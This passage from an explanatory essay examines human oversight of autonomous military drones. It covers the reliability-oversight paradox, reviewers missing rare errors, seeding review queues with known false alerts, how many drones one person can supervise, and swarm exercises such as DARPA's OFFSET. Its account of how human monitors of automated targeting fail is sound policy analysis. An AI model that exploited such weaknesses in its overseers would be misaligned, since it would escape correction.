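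Software doesn't get tired, frightened or angry. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a military robot could also take more risks to avoid a mistake, because it doesn't need to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot before the man in the field turns round, whereas a drone could fly closer, even at the risk of being shot down. The Vincennes crew misreported an airliner that their system had identified correctly, and soldiers at Borris fired at what may have been an airliner far above them.

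For a familiar object in good light, a well-tested model could easily make fewer errors than an exhausted crew. Requiring human identification might then lead to more deaths. But darkness and dust also make the model less accurate, so an army should compare it with a tired crew in the conditions in which both will work. The test can cover judgments about whether a man is a combatant only if someone knows the correct answer.

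It may also be better to replace the tired reviewer with a rested one. A unit that can't do so is limited in how much fighting it can supervise.

### The reliability–oversight paradox

Vasankari uses the term "reliability-oversight paradox" for an ethical problem with autonomous systems. Oversight seems most necessary when a machine might fail, but improving the machine can make the overseer less useful.

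Suppose first that an unreliable machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. As in the earlier example, a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. The reviewer removes 160 errors and adds 80, so the total falls from 200 to 120.

Now suppose the developers improve the machine until only ten recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. The same reviewer catches eight of them but rejects 99 of the 990 right ones. The total rises from ten to 101, and the person whose job is to prevent errors has become the main source of them. In general, if e is the machine's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects, review reduces the number of errors only when:

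h × e > f × (1 − e)

For this reviewer, the machine's error rate has to exceed about 11%.

Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in crowded images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A reviewer who almost never sees a bad recommendation has a similar task. The few remaining errors may also be the hardest to spot, and the reviewer gets little practice at spotting them.

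If the army removes the reviewer, nobody will catch the remaining errors, and one of them could be a strike on a school. Nobody will be in place to notice when the enemy changes its camouflage and the error rate rises back to 20%, either. So as the machine becomes more reliable, routine review becomes harder to justify, but the army has a greater need for someone who can recognize an unusual failure.

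This reasoning weights every error equally, which makes the paradox look worse than it is for strikes. If killing a civilian is 99 times as bad as letting a fighter go, the reviewer's eight catches outweigh the 99 mistaken rejections by a factor of eight. Review would then remain worthwhile until the machine's error rate fell to about 0.13%. At a ratio of ten to one, the threshold would be about 1.2%. The detector in the earlier scene is also far from the point where the paradox applies, since 73% of its alerts were false. The paradox is more relevant to routine tasks such as recognizing tanks in daylight.

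Airport security uses a technique that could partly remedy inattention among reviewers. Screening machines sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, which keeps staff alert and measures how many of these images they miss. An army could similarly add known false alerts to a reviewer's queue. It would need a very reliable way to prevent a strike if the reviewer approved one, so training exercises are a safer place to start.

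#### Human support

Vasankari proposes teamwork in which humans support the system instead of simply overseeing it. In the dissertation, Vasankari also calls for ways to feed operators' corrections and labels back into military data systems. On a drone mission, support could mean that the operator supplies information the model lacks. If the software flagged an object as either a rifle or a hoe, for example, the operator would phone a local unit or send the drone round again.

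This makes better use of a person than asking them to approve or reject a decision the machine has already made. The building-inspection drone that consults an appraiser and Agarwal's selective delegation work in much the same way.

A system that alerts the operator only when the model's confidence is low won't do so when the model is confidently wrong. Calling the operator's role "support" might also suggest that the machine leads and the person assists it, which would make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The operator should therefore still be able to stop the mission without being prompted, which preserves some oversight.

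### One person supervising many drones

Armies hope that autonomy will let one person handle many drones. Engineers estimate the limit, called fan-out, from how long a drone can safely go without attention (N) and how long each period of attention lasts (A):

number of drones = (N + A) / A

If each drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can manage ten drones. If the person must also spend three minutes checking a target from each drone, each needs four minutes of attention and one person can manage only three drones.

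Even this is too optimistic, because a drone may have to wait while the operator deals with another one or works out what is going on. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these delays to their predictions for a simulated mission. The number of drones one person could control fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. The reduction was still 36% when the drones acted unless the operator intervened.

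An earlier experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared these two roles directly. People supervised one, two or four simulated drones during a search for targets. The software waited for consent in some sessions, acted unless the person objected in others, and left control fully manual in the rest. Its advice was either always right or right 95% of the time. Performance was clearly better when the software waited for consent than under either alternative. This is some of the most direct evidence for keeping a human in the loop, but it comes from a simulator with very accurate advice and at most four drones.

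DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later tried much larger numbers of robots. Its OFFSET programme, begun in 2017, aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. The final field exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an Army base on the Kentucky-Tennessee border.

*Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of one of the teams' commanders there. The researchers estimated workload from several components, using objective measurements and the commander's own ratings. The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions. The researchers conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on realistic missions.

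This is an impressive result for giving orders to a swarm, because the commander could send a group to surround a building and leave the individual routes to software. It is much weaker evidence about identifying targets, because many of the things the robots had to find were represented by coded markers they could read. Reading markers doesn't test whether the robots would mistake a civilian for a target. The result also comes from one team, and a commander who is briefly overloaded in an exercise may miss nothing important, which might not be true in a real mission.

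Reports from Ukraine describe much smaller groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that units using software from the company Swarmer typically attacked with three drones and a crew of three. The software let the drones coordinate when to strike, but a person still authorized the attack. CSIS's more recent count of three to six people for one small drone and one target also suggests that supervision on the scale of OFFSET is far from normal practice.

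In Jackson's recent experiments, people who distrusted one drone also came to distrust a reliable one beside it. In a swarm of 100, a few drones with faulty detectors might therefore lead a supervisor to ignore good alerts from the others, though nobody has tested this at that scale.

A supervisor must also divide the time available to intervene among the drones. If ten drones locked on at once from a kilometre away, the 36 seconds of flight would leave less than four seconds for each picture. Staggering the attacks would give the supervisor more time but would warn the defenders.

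### Which proposals researchers have tested

Most tests cover only one part of a proposal, such as whether people follow advice or whether the guidance steers correctly. Few measure whether the proposal as a whole prevents wrongful strikes.

| Proposal | Closest test | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every strike | Ruff and colleagues' simulator; experiments on strike decisions by students, soldiers and cadets | Real reviewers working through a queue for a whole shift |
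| Limits on area, time and target | The reported ten-drone test in Ukraine | Confirmation of what the drones hit, and any civilians |
| Control across a system's life | Tests of detectors on new sites and in bad weather | Whether better early control leads to fewer wrongful strikes |
| Ban on autonomous targeting | None | Whether states would comply and inspectors could tell |
| Stricter civilian-harm limits | None | Whether officers would apply them or hide the software's role |
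| Human support | Agarwal and colleagues' delegation of factual statements | Drone footage, time pressure and an opponent |

The lack of a test is a weaker objection to a ban or a legal limit than to approval, because no laboratory can reproduce an agreement between states. A fairly inexpensive exercise could compare approval with human support. Crews would review the same hour of footage of actors playing farmers and fighters under each arrangement, while the organizers counted wrongful strikes, missed fighters and the seconds spent on each alert.

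The United States may soon have an obvious organizer for such a trial. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Senate committee's draft separately recommends a robotics command responsible for joint training and doctrine. Such a command could use its own exercises to determine how many alerts one officer can properly check in an hour, and write that number into its orders.
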